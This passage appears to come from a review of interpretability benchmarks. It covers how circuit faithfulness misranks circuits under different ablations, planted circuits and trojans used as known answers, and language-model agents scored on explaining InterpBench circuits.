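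They measured a circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between its outputs and the whole network's, where a smaller divergence means higher faithfulness. On 100 other prompts, they measured its behaviour as how often its top answer matched the whole network's. For Greater-Than, they checked whether the year was late enough. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with worse behaviour has higher faithfulness. For example, a pair is misranked if one circuit matches 97% of answers and the other matches 90%, but the second has the smaller divergence. Both circuits in a pair were always the same size, so neither had the advantage of keeping more of the network.

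In the first experiment, which involved no discovery method, Geng and colleagues made variants of each reference circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with components from outside it. When they compared variants with each other under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks.

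The share of misranked pairs could vary greatly with the type of ablation. On Greater-Than, it was 4.4% with resampling, 6.2% with mean ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the preferred circuit's behaviour was 25.5 percentage points worse on average. But in comparisons between the IOI reference circuit and its variants, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

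Most of the mistakes under resampling were small. On the pretrained-model tasks, choosing between two variants by faithfulness gave a circuit that was worse by 5 points or more in only 333 of about 50,500 pairs (0.7%). Under zero ablation, this happened in 21% of pairs.

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four circuit discovery methods 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, adjusted every circuit to the size of the reference, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked. "Edge-SP" is subnetwork probing on edges.

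| Method | Pretrained, resampling | Pretrained, mean | Pretrained, zero | InterpBench, resampling | InterpBench, mean | InterpBench, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

On the pretrained-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The choice of metric had little effect. Over all four methods together, the rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the probability difference.

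But the average loss in these misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Each of the 100 prompts counts for a full point, so some of the circuits that scored worse may be no worse on a larger test. A researcher who uses faithfulness to choose between two runs of the same method will sometimes choose the worse circuit, but under resampling the loss will usually be small. Losses under zero ablation can be much larger, averaging 11.8 points for Edge-SP on the pretrained-model tasks.

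### The standard of quality

Geng and colleagues judge every circuit by its behaviour under resampling, even when they compute faithfulness with another ablation. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently. If they had measured behaviour under zero ablation, the rankings from resampling might have looked mistaken instead. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argued, neither ranking is simply wrong.

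Results on InterpBench give some reason to trust the standard. The known circuits matched 97% to 100% of the whole network's answers, and variants generally did worse as more of the circuit was exchanged. But InterpBench networks learned their circuits through swaps between inputs, which is what resampling does, so this test favours resampling. On the Python task, even the reference circuit matched only 34% of answers, and all the circuits being compared there behave badly.

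A circuit can also reproduce a network's answers without being the true circuit. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the average EAP-IG circuit matched at least as many answers as the known one. Circuit size is part of the reason. To keep everything the known components send out, Geng and colleagues had to include all their outgoing edges, which in one network expanded the circuit from 30 edges to 587. A method that may choose any 587 edges has many other ways to reproduce the answers. Geng and colleagues accept that their study shows failures to rank circuits by behaviour and does not establish which mechanism a network uses.

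### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it still works with the changed inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour differed by at least 0.5 points and the misranking held on both sets of prompts. Half of the pairs came from each group of tasks, and 50 used resampling, 25 mean ablation and 25 zero ablation.

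For each pair, they restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections and left the other replacements in place. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A pair counted as repaired if the same selection reversed the faithfulness ranking on both the first and second sets of prompts.

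This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically one receiving component and 17 connections. The rankings depend on what the circuit receives from outside, sometimes through very few connections.

It is less certain whether distortion caused the original mistakes. Each pair had up to 50 chances to be repaired, and a ranking that small changes can reverse may simply be fragile. Interpreting the 96 would require knowing how often the same search can reverse a correct ranking. In the 50 resampling cases, faithfulness and behaviour disagreed even though both were measured on the same prompts with the same kind of replacement. That disagreement must arise because one score compares whole distributions and the other compares top answers, even if restoring signals can change the result. Geng and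 colleagues present restoration only as a diagnosis, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it could not compute itself.

### Other planted answers

The planted answer can also be a description instead of a circuit. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built functions with known descriptions. A tool must work out a description using only inputs it chooses and the outputs they produce. This tests explanations of what a function does, but not of how a network computes it.

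Casper and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in image classifiers. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. They then tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify the trigger. The classifier otherwise learns from ordinary images, so this test is more realistic than one on a network that performs a single small task. However, the known answer covers only the trigger, not the mechanism behind it.

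*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses InterpBench to test explanations of circuits. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components. An agent, which is a language model that can write and run code, receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It must assign each component one of five roles, describe what that component does, and work out the network's task. In the running-fraction network, for instance, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator".

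For each component, the agent observes activations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening, with up to three attempts. Two language models score the descriptions and tasks, and the lower score counts. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a circuit in the pretrained model Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. In that test, people judged the descriptions.

| Model behind the agent | Roles correct | Description score | Tasks correct | Llama-3-8B, correct descriptions |
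|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not tested |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could score 0.44 by always answering "mapper", the role of 72 of the 163 components. Agents can also identify the task without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but intervened on the network in only 15 of them and never loaded it in 4. The component descriptions are a better test, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them, though stronger models have appeared since.

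### From planted circuits to real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that success on a small planted circuit may not carry over to a large network that learned from ordinary data. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have fewer than two components on average and ten at most, while the IOI circuit in GPT-2 has 26 attention heads. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so a method never has to separate one circuit from thousands of others.

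Some of the results above support the objection. Gemini narrowly had the best description score on planted circuits, but it gave only one correct description in Llama-3-8B, where it often described signals that only correlated with the answer as causes. Ten components in one circuit are a small sample, but the difference is large. Geng and colleagues' misranking rates under resampling were also higher on the pretrained-model tasks (18.0%) than on InterpBench (8.7%), although the tasks and circuits differ in many other ways.

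Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that fails on these simple networks won't be faithful on large ones either. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it makes failure more informative than success. But EAP is probably an exception, because unusually small gradients may have caused its failure on InterpBench. Lindner and colleagues made the same point about compiled networks, which may lack something a good method relies on in real ones.

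Planting a circuit is also difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) wanted more known circuits to train a model that predicts which edges of an unfamiliar network belong to its circuit. They applied Gupta and colleagues' procedure to 30 further programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving 8 networks.

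Longer training or other settings might have worked for the 21 programs that failed. These programs may also have been harder to plant than the 59 that Gupta and colleagues had already used from the same source. But the failures suggest that a collection of planted circuits favours programs that fit easily into the components assigned to them. A network that learns a task freely has no such restriction and may arrange the computation quite differently.

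Many of the networks in InterpBench also share the same circuit. Of the 84 networks that Tan and colleagues considered, one was defective and 48 had the same circuit as one of 8 others, leaving 35 different circuits. A method that does well on most of the 84 networks may therefore have succeeded on only a few kinds of circuit.
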